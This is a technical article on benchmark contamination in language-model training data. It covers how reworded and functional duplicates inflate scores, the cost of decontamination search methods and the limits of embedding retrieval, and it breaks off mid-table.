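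Training on exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles raised the model's score on the benchmark, but training on reworded versions barely changed it. When the training puzzles combined shuffled clues, replaced categories and reworded text, the score fell by more than 8 points. The researchers suggest that these puzzles differed too much from the originals. The model had already trained on exact copies of about half the benchmark, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it.

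On MBPP, duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 7 points, a modest gain given that each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. They also raised the score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which doesn't fit the idea of shallow generalization. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the training solutions with a comment above nearly every line, and they may have taught the model more about programming in general.

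The paper concludes that duplication drives the gains, since training on close neighbours that were not duplicates produced none. For MuSR this is weaker evidence than it looks, because even the closest texts were hardly close. Their cosine was about 0.4, a level at which the study found few duplicates. The model's score on the unseen half also rose by 21 points when it trained on exact copies of the other half, which are not duplicates of the unseen mysteries. That gain came from practice on the same kind of puzzle, with good worked answers. The quality of those answers mattered too, since the model reached about 82% instead of 86% or 87% in a shorter run with a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini.

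### Four duplicates in ten thousand

In those experiments, the model trained almost entirely on benchmark problems. A second set mixed the duplicates with ordinary data. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that four in every 10,000 training texts are duplicates of any given MBPP problem, because about 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to a problem were duplicates. They then took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with new versions of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. They trained three models on this mixture for ten passes and compared each with a copy of the same model trained on clean data.

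On the 125 mysteries with no duplicates in the mixture, the contaminated models finished 10 to 11 points ahead of the clean ones. The result was clearest for two Qwen models. For Olmo 3, the contaminated and clean models showed no difference after five passes, and part of the contaminated model's later lead arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

This is better evidence than training on benchmark problems alone, but the rate of duplicates is not really natural for MuSR, which had none in the corpus. The rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are far more commonplace, and it may be too high even for MBPP. If it applied to all 257 test problems, up to a tenth of all training texts would be duplicates of some problem, or fewer if some texts match several problems.

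### How much an altered copy adds to memory

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (Igor Shilov, Matthieu Meeus and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye; final version in *Nature Communications*, January 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that models memorise altered copies of a text, but shared wording matters much more than shared meaning.

The experiment measures how many exact copies an altered copy is worth:

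1. A language model writes 200 new passages of 100 tokens each.
2. For a random half of the passages, the researchers insert the original and nine altered copies into a public-domain book. They leave the other half out.
3. They train an existing model further on the books, in a single pass.
4. They use the probabilities that the model assigns to the original passages to guess which ones it has seen. The more often the guess is right, the more the model has memorised.
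5. They repeat the training with different numbers of exact copies and find the number that gives the same result.

If nine altered copies have the same effect as about six more exact copies, each altered copy is worth about two-thirds of an exact one. These are the values for GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model:

| How the copy differs from the original | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
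| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 of 100 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 20 of 100 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

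A copy with 15 random tokens in it, though partly nonsense, helped the model memorise the original more than any paraphrase did. Paraphrases that kept more of the original's wording were also worth more. GPT-4o's were worth the most and kept about 29 of the original's four-token runs on average, followed by Mistral's with about 16 and Llama's with about 8. When the researchers replaced ten tokens, choosing plausible words instead of random ones added only 0.11 to a copy's worth. By this measure, sentence B, which changes one word of the bleach warning, should help a model recite sentence A far more than sentence C would, even though C gives the same warning.

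Lightly edited text can contribute nearly as much to memorisation as exact copies, but the paraphrases contributed only about an eighth to a third as much. Ntumba (2026) blurs this distinction in an Imperial College London news article, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, by reporting that reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies.

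Lightly edited copies are common in real training data. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens from which its developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times. From a scan of 5% of the corpus, they estimated that each passage had, on average, about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. One source is a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes in which little changes except the name and a few facts. Removing every copy that shared a run of 20 tokens with the original would still have left thousands. Passages repeated this often are not typical, and a test question would usually have far fewer copies.

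### Reciting a text and solving a problem

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. The memory experiment tests how familiar a model is with a particular string of tokens. The meaning of a passage doesn't determine its exact words, so a paraphrase does little to help a model predict them. The benchmark experiment tests whether a model gets the right answer, and in a murder mystery the clues determine the answer. A new story with the same clues gives the model practice in reasoning from them.

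Both effects appear in the results for Qwen3-8B, one of the models trained on diluted duplicates. These are its scores after ten passes:

| Training data | Mysteries with copies in the training data | Other mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| With functional duplicates | 73.6% | 68.9% |
| With exact copies | 99.2% | 65.6% |

After training on exact copies, the model answered almost every mystery it had seen, scoring 26 points higher than after training on duplicates with the same logic. This advantage depends on the exact text, as the memory experiment would predict. On the other mysteries, remembering particular stories did not help, and the two kinds of training did about equally well, with a three-point difference that is not statistically significant. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern. On the mysteries it had seen, it scored 100% with exact copies and 77.6% with duplicates,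 and on the rest it scored about 75% with both.

How much a model gains in each way may depend on its size and training. The models in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* only memorised the MATH problems. They had at most 344 million parameters and were trained on the test problems during pretraining. The Olmo and Qwen models were at least twenty times as large and were trained on worked reasoning. Shilov and colleagues also caution that larger models trained from scratch might memorise more by meaning than theirs did.

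The right search therefore depends on the harm to be prevented. To keep a model from reciting a private letter, the first step is to look for lightly edited copies, which near-duplicate search over short passages can find. Preventing inflated test scores also requires looking for the same problem in other words. The gains on unseen mysteries suggest that a model could still improve through practice on similar problems even if every duplicate were removed.

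### What developers do now

Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases, from GPT-3 in 2020 to Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and found that every method the developers named for finding test questions in training data compares strings. The n-grams ranged from 10 to 20 units, and none of the developers reported using MinHash to remove test questions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic check but does not explain it. The survey covers only what companies disclosed, and they may do more than they publish.

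The *K2-Horizon* report, from November 2026, says of its n-gram filter, "A benchmark item that was paraphrased or translated will not be found." The developers had raised the filter's minimum match from five tokens to eight. They checked their data against 208 benchmarks and removed matches for the 18 whose results they report. The filter found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, about 172,000 of which were close to exact matches. Two general-knowledge exams, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of them.

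By this measure, contamination was rare, affecting at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond had no matches. But the measure covers only copies that keep much of the original wording, and a growing share of training data doesn't keep the wording of its sources. The K2-Horizon developers generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. They also used a public web collection, and about three-quarters of the tokens they kept from it were synthetic, including rephrasings and translations of web pages. If one of those pages contained a test question, the rewriting could have hidden it from the filter. Spiesberger and colleagues note that Olmo 3's corpus contained relatively few such rephrasings, so the problem may be worse for other developers.

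The K2-Horizon team had an embedding index of 4 billion passages from its own corpus. The team used the index to find source documents for writing synthetic text, and the report does not describe using it for decontamination.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models released in the same month, describes a similar filter adapted for Arabic. The developers first merged variant spellings, since a different form of one letter would otherwise prevent a match. They also counted n-grams with their own tokenizer, because eight of its tokens cover about four Arabic words. Eight tokens from a common OpenAI tokenizer cover fewer than two, which would be far too short a match.

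In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA used the retrieve-and-judge system to remove 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data. The removed samples matched 1,808 test questions, or 6.0% of all the questions in 30 benchmarks. The judge detected 87.5% of the Terminal-Bench copies and 79.1% of the GPQA copies across all the kinds of alteration NVIDIA tested. NVIDIA plans to release the system as part of its open data tools.

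NVIDIA's 6% is lower than the 76% and 100% found in Olmo 3's data partly because the benchmarks and corpora differ, and partly because NVIDIA uses a narrower definition of contamination. NVIDIA removes a sample only if the judge rates the contamination as severe, while the Olmo 3 study counts any text that teaches the needed algorithm. Developers could not delete every MBPP match under the broader definition, because a model meant to write programs has to see functions that filter lists and compute volumes. Spiesberger and colleagues instead recommend using benchmarks whose problems change continually, and testing on a second benchmark from the same field to see whether an improvement carries over.

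## What it costs to search a trillion tokens by each method

The embedding search of Olmo 3's training data covered all of the post-training text but only 1% of the pretraining text, while exact search engines routinely cover entire corpora. The difference is mostly due to compute, because an embedding search has to run a neural network over every token before the first query.

FineWeb-Edu is useful for comparing costs because the SoftMatcha 2 paper reports indexing all of it with two different tools on the same type of rented machine. The corpus has 1.4 trillion tokens, or 6.7 terabytes (TB) of text. The machine had 128 virtual processors, 1 TB of memory and 30 TB of fast disk. Figures with an asterisk are estimates, mostly scaled up from runs on other corpora.

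| Method | Size of index | Time to build | Time per query | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup (infini-gram) | 9.9 TB, plus the text | 61.2 hours | 11 milliseconds | the machine described above |
| Exact lookup (infini-gram mini) | 2.9 TB* | 5 to 9 days* | 0.4 seconds or more | 128 virtual processors, 2 TB of memory |
| Soft matching (SoftMatcha 2) | 21.6 TB, with the text | 53.8 hours | 278 milliseconds | the machine described above |
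| MinHash, one signature per document | 0.7 TB* | 3.5 hours* | none (a single batch run) | 32 V100 GPUs |
| Embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter encoder | 44 TB* | 10,000 GPU-hours* | minutes to hours* | H100 GPUs to build, disks to search |
| The same embeddings, compressed | 0.34 TB* | slightly longer* | under a second* | one server with about 0.5 TB of memory |

For infini-gram and SoftMatcha 2, 95% of queries finished within the time shown.

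### Exact and soft search

Exact search needs disk space and a long sort, but no GPUs. A suffix array stores one position for every token. At five bytes each, 1.4 trillion positions take up 6.9 TB, which is most of infini-gram's index. SoftMatcha 2 instead stores runs of 12 tokens, which would take up 56 TB without compression of the repeats. *SoftMatcha 2* reports that the compressed index is 2.2 times the size of infini-gram's, but only one of the two indexes in that comparison includes the text. When both include it, SoftMatcha 2 needs only about 30% more disk space than infini-gram.

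Xu and colleagues report that infini-gram mini's index is 44% of the size of its corpus and needs no separate copy of the text. The smaller index takes longer to build, however. They indexed 46 TB of text in 50 days on one machine, and at the speeds they recorded for different corpora, FineWeb-Edu would take five to nine days. The SoftMatcha 2 team's attempt to index all of FineWeb-Edu this way timed out, but a fifth of it took 22.2 hours, which also suggests about five days for the whole corpus.

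Queries are slower too. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, but a 1,000-character string took 25 seconds on a corpus of 16.7 TB. The index stays on disk during a search, though, so the machine needs little memory.

### MinHash on GPUs and on ordinary processors

MinHash also takes little compute by the standards of the field. The tool in *SEDD* processed the 1.2 trillion tokens of RedPajama in 2.9 hours on 32 V100s, an older type of GPU, for a total of 93 GPU-hours. Computing the signatures took only 23 minutes. Most of the remaining two and a half hours went to comparisons, because the tool compares every pair of documents in a bucket, and the number of pairs grows faster than the corpus. FineWeb-Edu is about 15% larger than RedPajama and would take roughly 3.5 hours.

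Without GPUs, the same job takes weeks. A widely used program took 6 to 7.5 hours to process 100 gigabytes (GB) of text on 64 processor cores. At that speed, FineWeb-Edu would take 17 to 21 days.

The signatures are small. SEDD uses 128 hash functions, so each signature takes 512 bytes at four bytes per value. If documents in FineWeb-Edu average 1,000 tokens, there are about 1.4 billion of them, and their signatures take up 0.7 TB. Searching for short passages requires a signature for each chunk instead. With 256-token chunks, there would be 5.4 billion signatures, taking up about 2.8 TB.

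The table of buckets can take up more space than the signatures. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table with Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To record an item, the program hashes it to several positions and sets those bits to one. To look an item up, it checks the same positions. If any bit is zero, the item is new, and if all are one, the item was probably recorded earlier. LSHBloom keeps one filter for each band of the signature and counts a document as a duplicate if any filter returns a match for its band.

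For n documents and a false-positive rate of p, each filter needs

bits = −n × ln(p) / (ln 2)²

With nine bands and an overall error rate of one in ten billion, each filter needs about 53 bits per document. For 10 billion documents the nine filters fill 590 GB, compared with 46 TB for an ordinary table. In a test on 39 million academic papers, LSHBloom used 11 GB and three hours, while ordinary MinHash with LSH used more than 200 GB and 37 hours. (The paper also gives a figure of 277 TB for an ordinary table of 5 billion documents, but that is about ten times what its own measurements imply.)

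The filters are better suited to deleting duplicates than to finding text, because they don't record which document set which bits. LSHBloom can report that a page has a near-duplicate, but it can't locate the other copy.

### The price of embedding every token

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* used dense retrieval to search Olmo 3 data. Embedding the 260 GB of text with an 8-billion-parameter encoder took about 384 GPU-hours on H100s. FineWeb-Edu has 26 times as much text, so embedding it the same way would take about 10,000 GPU-hours.

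*Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a report on a web search model, prices an H200 at $3 an hour. The H200 is similar to the H100 but has more memory. At that price, embedding FineWeb-Edu would cost about $30,000.

Counting arithmetic operations gives nearly the same figure. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation that a forward pass through a network takes two operations per parameter for each token. An encoder with 8 billion parameters would therefore need about 2.2 × 10²² operations for FineWeb-Edu. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it averages 60% of that, the job takes 10,200 GPU-hours.

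The same approximation shows how embedding a corpus compares with training a model on it. Training also runs the network backwards, which takes another four operations per parameter, for a total of six. If E is the size of the encoder, M the size of the model and T the number of tokens, then

embedding cost / training cost = (2 × E × T) / (6 × M × T) = E / (3 × M)

The length of the corpus cancels out. For a model with 7 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter encoder adds 8/21, or 38%, to the compute needed for training. A small encoder with 0.6 billion parameters adds about 3%. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the larger encoder adds 0.7% and the smaller one 0.05%. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and M should count only those. Overlapping chunks, such as the ones NVIDIA uses, require more compute because the encoder reads some tokens more than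 once.

The small encoder could embed FineWeb-Edu in about 750 GPU-hours, for about $2,300, if GPUs ran it as efficiently as the large one. Small networks often use GPUs less efficiently, so the true figures are probably higher.

Embedding search also requires storing the vectors. Splitting FineWeb-Edu into 256-token chunks gives 5.4 billion vectors, one per chunk. The large encoder's vectors have 4,096 numbers each and, at two bytes per number, take up 44 TB, more than six times as much as the text. The small encoder's vectors have 1,024 numbers each and take up 11 TB.

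### How to shrink a vector to 64 bytes

Few machines can hold 44 TB in memory, so large search systems compress the vectors. A common method, product quantisation, works like this for a vector of 4,096 numbers:

1. The program cuts every vector into 64 pieces of 64 numbers.
2. For each of the 64 positions, it finds 256 typical pieces by clustering a sample of the corpus, and numbers them from 0 to 255.
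3. It replaces every piece of every vector with the number of the most similar typical piece, which fits in one byte.

Each vector shrinks from 8,192 bytes to 64, so all 5.4 billion fit in about 340 GB. To score a query, the program multiplies each piece of the query vector by the 256 typical pieces for that position and saves the results. It then scores each stored vector by adding 64 of the saved results.

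The scores are approximate. Suppose the program cuts a passage's vector, (8, 6, 1, 2), into two pieces, and the most similar typical pieces are (7, 7) and (0, 2). For the query (4, 3, 2, 1), the exact score is 32 + 18 + 2 + 2 = 54, but the program calculates 28 + 21 + 0 + 2 = 51. A worse passage with an approximate score of 52 would rank higher.

Scoring billions of vectors still takes time, so the program also groups them into clusters and searches only the few closest to the query. This method, called an inverted file, makes searches much faster, but the program misses the best match if it lies just inside a cluster that was skipped. Because of both shortcuts, this kind of search is called approximate nearest-neighbour search.

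*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used both on CompactDS, a collection of 1.9 billion passages. The full vectors, with 768 numbers each, took up more than 5 TB. The index took up 456 GB at 256 bytes per vector and 125 GB at 64 bytes. The 456 GB index fits in the memory of a single server and returns results in less than a second. Scaled to 5.4 billion vectors, the 125 GB index would take up about 355 GB, close to the estimate for FineWeb-Edu.

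They measured the loss by giving the retrieved passages to a language model and testing it on exam questions. Its average score was 55.1% with the larger index and 54.1% with the smaller one. This small drop is encouraging for question answering, but it is weak evidence about recall in a search for copies. Several passages may help a model answer the same question, so missing one hardly matters, whereas someone looking for a particular leaked question needs the passage that contains it.

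Lyu and colleagues also tried to correct the ranking by retrieving 1,000 candidates from the compressed index and rescoring them with uncompressed vectors stored on disk. Rescoring with the same encoder made no real difference (53.6%, compared with 53.8% without rescoring), but using a larger encoder raised the result to 55.1%. Rescoring cannot recover a passage that the compressed search missed, so an auditor who plans to show every candidate to a judge would gain more from a longer list than from a better-ordered one.

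### Large indexes in use

In 2024, Shao and colleagues released MassiveDS, the first open index of about this size. It holds 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code in chunks of up to 256 words. They embedded the chunks with a small encoder of 177 million parameters and left the vectors uncompressed. Lyu and colleagues report that the index takes up 12.4 TB and that a query takes several minutes unless the whole index is in memory.

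A search that takes several minutes is too slow for a chatbot but acceptable for an audit. A program can also read all the vectors from disk and compare each one with thousands of queries in a single pass, without losing accuracy to compression. At 5 GB a second, one pass through 44 TB takes about two and a half hours.

Shao and colleagues also saved computation by removing duplicates only from the 1,000 chunks they retrieved for each query. They estimated that removing duplicates from the entire collection with a Bloom filter would take 1.5 TB of memory and 933 processor-hours, and that MinHash would need more of both. Removing duplicates after retrieval would also stop word-for-word copies from crowding reworded ones out of the results.

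CompactDS is smaller than MassiveDS partly because Lyu and colleagues kept only 172 billion higher-quality words of the 894 billion from Common Crawl. A developer looking for leaked questions or dangerous passages could not filter the text this way, because the discarded pages may contain them.

By 2026, companies were running much larger indexes. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid GPU-CPU Retrieval for Personalized Search at Ultra-Large Scale*, describe a Meta search system that holds vectors for tens of billions of public documents in the memory of ordinary servers. That is several times the number of chunks in FineWeb-Edu, though each vector has only 384 numbers. A separate GPU index covers about a billion documents with a more complex model. Fu, Sun and colleagues calculate that GPU capacity for the larger index would cost about four times as much as ordinary processors.

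Academic indexes are still far smaller. For *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) built compressed indexes with an 8-billion-parameter encoder. These indexes covered at most 20 billion tokens, about 1.5% of FineWeb-Edu.

A bigger index also makes each search harder. In the *Octen-WebGR* tests, a dense retriever had to find the web page that users wanted. When the index grew from 2 million pages to 201 million, the share of searches in which it ranked the right page first fell by 22 percentage points. Xu, Zhang and colleagues explain that a larger index contains more pages that are close to a query by chance. This should be a problem in any large index, although their task differs from finding reworded copies because they embedded web addresses and popular queries instead of page text. The usual remedy is to retrieve more candidates, which means more of them have to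 be judged.

### Streaming the corpus past a list

An index pays off when people will keep asking new questions. A developer who wants to decontaminate a corpus already knows the questions, and can reverse the procedure:

1. An encoder embeds the known texts, and the program keeps their vectors in memory.
2. The encoder reads the corpus one chunk at a time.
3. The program compares each chunk's vector with every vector on the list.
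4. If the chunk is among the closest so far to any known text, the program saves its location and score. It then discards the vector.

The list of vectors for MMLU's 14,042 test questions takes about 115 MB, compared with 44 TB for an index of the corpus. The search is also exact because it compares full vectors and skips no clusters.

Comparing vectors adds almost nothing to the computation. Embedding one chunk of 256 tokens with the large encoder takes about 4 trillion operations, while comparing its vector with all of MMLU takes about 115 million. The comparisons would take as many operations as the embedding only if the list to compare against held about 500 million texts.

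Streaming therefore saves storage and memory but hardly any GPU time. The first list still costs about $30,000 with the large encoder, and so does the next one if the developer kept no vectors. Storing the 44 TB of vectors would cost about $900 a month, assuming a monthly price of $20 per terabyte, so keeping them is probably cheaper for a developer who expects a second list within two years.

Using two encoders cuts the GPU time as well. The small encoder could embed the entire corpus and be used to select the 1,000 closest chunks for each MMLU question, at most 14 million in all. The large encoder would then embed only those chunks, which would take about 26 GPU-hours instead of 10,000. This method misses any copy that the small encoder ranks below the top 1,000.

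For the other methods, a program can likewise store the n-grams or MinHash signatures of the known texts in a small table and check each document against it. This check needs no GPU, and developers can rerun it whenever a new benchmark appears.

### The judge's share

A judge's cost depends on how many candidates it reads. Suppose the instructions, the known text, the retrieved chunk and the answer come to 1,000 tokens per candidate, and the judge costs $1 per million tokens. Each candidate then costs a tenth of a cent. Checking all of MMLU would cost about $280 with 20 candidates per question, $1,400 with 100 and $14,000 with 1,000. A stronger model might cost ten times as much.

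Judging 20 candidates per question costs little compared with embedding with the large encoder, but judging 1,000 costs several times as much as embedding with the small one. Without retrieval, judging all 5.4 billion chunks would cost $5.4 million for a single question.

A cheap judge can also screen candidates for an expensive one, as in the Olmo 3 study. This too can miss duplicates, because any that the cheap judge rejects never reach the expensive one.

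### Who can afford it

Embedding the training data with even the large encoder adds less than 1% to the cost of training a 400-billion-parameter model, and the developer already has the corpus and the GPUs. The K2-Horizon team had also embedded 4 billion passages for another purpose, so it had already covered much of the expense. A small laboratory has a stronger financial reason not to embed its data. If it trains a 7-billion-parameter model, the large encoder would add more than a third to the training cost, though the small one would add only about 3%.

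An outside auditor has less money and often needs to search more text. At $3 per GPU-hour, embedding the 260 GB of Olmo 3 data cost about $1,150. The whole pretraining corpus is at most a hundred times as large, so embedding all of it would take up to 38,400 GPU-hours and cost up to $115,000. With the small encoder, it might cost less than $9,000. A well-funded institute could pay either amount, but a university group would probably have to choose between using a better encoder and searching more of the corpus.

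A 1% sample can show roughly how common a type of text is, because a type that appears a million times in the corpus will appear about 10,000 times in the sample. But it is a poor way to look for one particular text. If the corpus contains a single copy, the sample has a 1% chance of including it. Even with 100 copies scattered at random, the chance of including at least one is only 63%.

An auditor cannot search the training data of most commercial models because it is private. The auditor could search Common Crawl instead, but that is expensive. Xu and colleagues estimate that infini-gram mini could index Common Crawl's petabyte of text in 1,200 machine-days. Embedding the same text with the large encoder would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours and cost $4.4 million. A developer could also run an auditor's list against the private corpus and return the matches, but the auditor would have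 to trust that the developer had searched all of it.

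## What a single vector per passage can and cannot distinguish

Developers who embed a whole corpus usually keep only one vector per passage, and every later search depends on it. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of dimensions in a vector limits which passages a search can return together. They also published LIMIT, a simple test on which leading encoders do very badly. LIMIT tests combinations of facts rather than paraphrase, so it doesn't measure recall on reworded text, but the weakness it exposes matters when a copy is a small part of a longer passage.

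### Which passages can come up together

Suppose an index holds four passages, each with a vector of two numbers. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the passages can sit on a circle at north, east, south and west. A query pointing north-east returns north and east as its top two results, but no query returns north and south, because east or west is always closer than one of them. The search can therefore return only four of the six possible pairs. With 100 passages on the circle, it can return at most 100 of 4,950 pairs, since the top two are always neighbours. In three dimensions, four passages can sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where all six pairs are possible because a query halfway between any two passages returns that pair.

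The general proof requires a gap: every passage in the wanted set must score at least 2γ higher than every passage outside it. Two queries that return different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries do not overlap. All these balls fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the dth power of the radius, so there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. If every set of k passages out of n is to be the top result of some query, then

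d ≥ log(number of sets of k passages) / log(1 + 1/γ)

For a gap of 0.2, γ is 0.1 and d dimensions can accommodate at most 11^d sets. A million passages form about 500 billion pairs, which require at least 12 dimensions. For the 5.4 billion chunks of FineWeb-Edu, the minimum is 19 dimensions for all pairs and 170 for all sets of 20. Even the small Qwen3 encoder has 1,024 dimensions.

Weller and colleagues also give figures for larger sets. With a billion passages, the formula requires 713 dimensions for sets of 100 and 6,177 for sets of 1,000. The second figure exceeds the 4,096 dimensions of the largest encoders in common use. But *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap cannot exceed about 1/√k in any number of dimensions. For sets of 100 that limit is 0.1, but the figures assume a gap of 0.2,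 which no embedding could achieve.

If no minimum gap is required, the number of dimensions needn't grow with the corpus. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for every set of k passages, or five for all pairs, although the gaps may be too tiny to use. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) covers the practical case. To get the largest possible gap for every set in a corpus of n passages, the number of dimensions must grow in proportion to k × log(n/k). For sets of 20, going from a million passages to a billion raises this number by only about 60%.

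A search for copies is also easier than the task in the theorem. The search only has to return one set of passages for each known text, not every possible set, and the vectors for copies of the same text tend to be close together. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a search would miss a reworded copy.

### Fifty thousand people and what they like

Weller and colleagues first tested the limit without any text. A program adjusted the query and passage vectors directly, trying to make every pair of passages the top two results for its own query. They added passages until the program failed, at 36 passages in 10 dimensions, 120 in 20 and 626 in 45. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated a limit of about 4 million passages for 1,024 dimensions. That is a long extrapolation, and the breaking point depends partly on the training method. Bangachev and colleagues needed far fewer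 dimensions with a different loss function.

LIMIT turns the same problem into plain English. Each of its 50,000 documents names a person and nearly 50 things the person likes, such as quokkas or apples. Each of the 1,000 queries is about one thing, as in "Who likes Quokkas?", and exactly two documents match. All the matches come from a group of 46 people, who form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. The table gives the percentage of matching documents that each method found:

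| Method | In the top 2 | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding (4,096 dimensions) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding (3,072) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever (4,096) | 3.0 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 23.1 | 34.6 | 54.8 |
| BM25 (keyword ranking) | 85.7 | 90.4 | 93.6 |

Too few dimensions cannot be the main reason for these scores. In a smaller version of the task with only the 46 people, freely adjusted vectors solved it in 12 dimensions, while Qwen3 Embedding, with 4,096 dimensions, put only 19% of the matches in its top two.

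Encoders may do poorly on LIMIT partly because its text is unfamiliar, since few real documents are lists of unrelated likes. Weller and colleagues trained an encoder on similar examples with other items, but it still found at most 2.8% of matches in its top ten results. Archish S and colleagues raised that figure for a small Qwen3 encoder from 1% to 40% by training on some of LIMIT's own queries and testing on the rest. The gain is hard to interpret because both groups of queries have the same 46 people as answers. The trained encoder found every match in its top 50, as it would if it had learned to return those people for any query. Training on queries that named two items raised the figure to 57%, but training on LIMIT also made the encoder much worse at ordinary web search.

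Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, trained a larger Qwen3 encoder until it answered all its LIMIT training queries correctly. On new queries it found 6.8% of matches, compared with 4.3% for picking two of the 46 people at random. For each query in 20 datasets, they also computed a vector meant to rank the right documents first. These vectors reached at least 95% recall on nearly all the datasets, while trained encoders rarely exceeded 50%. The stored vectors therefore left room for much better searches. This is a generous upper limit, though, because the program used the correct answers to compute the query vectors and could single out a few documents for reasons unrelated to meaning.

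*Learning to Select* (2026) also suggests that encoders use more dimensions than they need for any one query. Keeping only 20% to 40% of the dimensions, chosen separately for each query, typically worked as well as or better than using the full vector.

For a corpus search, the length of the lists in LIMIT probably matters more than the number of combinations. One vector has to represent nearly 50 unrelated facts, and a query about one of them may match that vector only weakly. This is probably also why dense retrieval failed in the FindMyText tests, where unrelated text surrounded the copies.

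Only one part of LIMIT involves rewording, a version of the small test in which Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". On this version, BM25, which had been almost perfect, lost more than 89% of its score and fell below most of the encoders, while Qwen3 Embedding lost 39%.

### Negation, word order and shared principles

Other tests, such as the negation test NevIR, are closer to the problem of paraphrase. Each NevIR item pairs two passages that differ only in a negation with two queries, one for each passage. A system gets credit only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, so random ranking scores 25%. In the original study, most systems scored no better than that.

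*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models on 1,380 pairs. Some recent encoders did better than earlier ones. Language models that read and reorder a list of passages did best, with a gain of about 20% over earlier approaches, but still did worse than people. Training on NevIR did not reliably help with a second test, where queries exclude something, such as a search for Dutch flowers other than tulips.

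Weak handling of negation produces more false matches than missed copies. A search for the warning in sentence A would probably also return "Mixing bleach with ammonia is safe" with a high score. Someone looking for copies of the warning could have a judge reject that sentence, but an auditor looking for dangerous advice would want it more than the warning.

Word order causes similar errors. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so averaging fixed word vectors gives both phrases the same vector. Modern encoders take order into account, but not reliably, as the ALEE results showed. The PAWS dataset contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, and the task is to decide which pairs are paraphrases. A judge makes the same decision after retrieval.

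BRIGHT tests the opposite case, in which a query and its matching passage depend on the same principle but may share little wording. According to *QReason* (2026), BRIGHT has 1,384 real queries from fields such as biology, economics and programming. In one task, the query is a programming problem and the matches are other problems that need the same technique. These matches are much like the functional duplicates in Olmo 3's training data.

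Scores on BRIGHT run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant passages rank near the top of the first ten results. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists 14.5 for BM25 and 24.4 for ReasonIR-8B, an encoder built for this kind of search. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) lists 33.8 for the newer BGE-Reasoner-8B. Competition mathematics is harder than most other subjects: BM25 scores 6.2 and ReasonIR-8B scores 14.7. Specialised encoders have more than doubled the score of keyword search, but they still rank many relevant passages low or leave them out of the top ten.

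### More passages, more false matches

All these tests use far fewer passages than a training corpus contains. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, explain why this matters. If each wrong passage has a chance p of scoring higher than the right one, and the passages are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so in an index of n passages is

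1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)

With p at one in a million, the chance is about 1% for 10,000 passages and over 99.9% for 8.8 million.

They tested this on real queries from the Bing search engine, starting with an index that held little besides the right passages and then adding others. The score is the average of 1/rank for the right passage, times 100, and a passage outside the top ten counts as zero:

| Method | 10,000 passages | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
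|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.9 | 63.9 | 40.1 | 17.6 |
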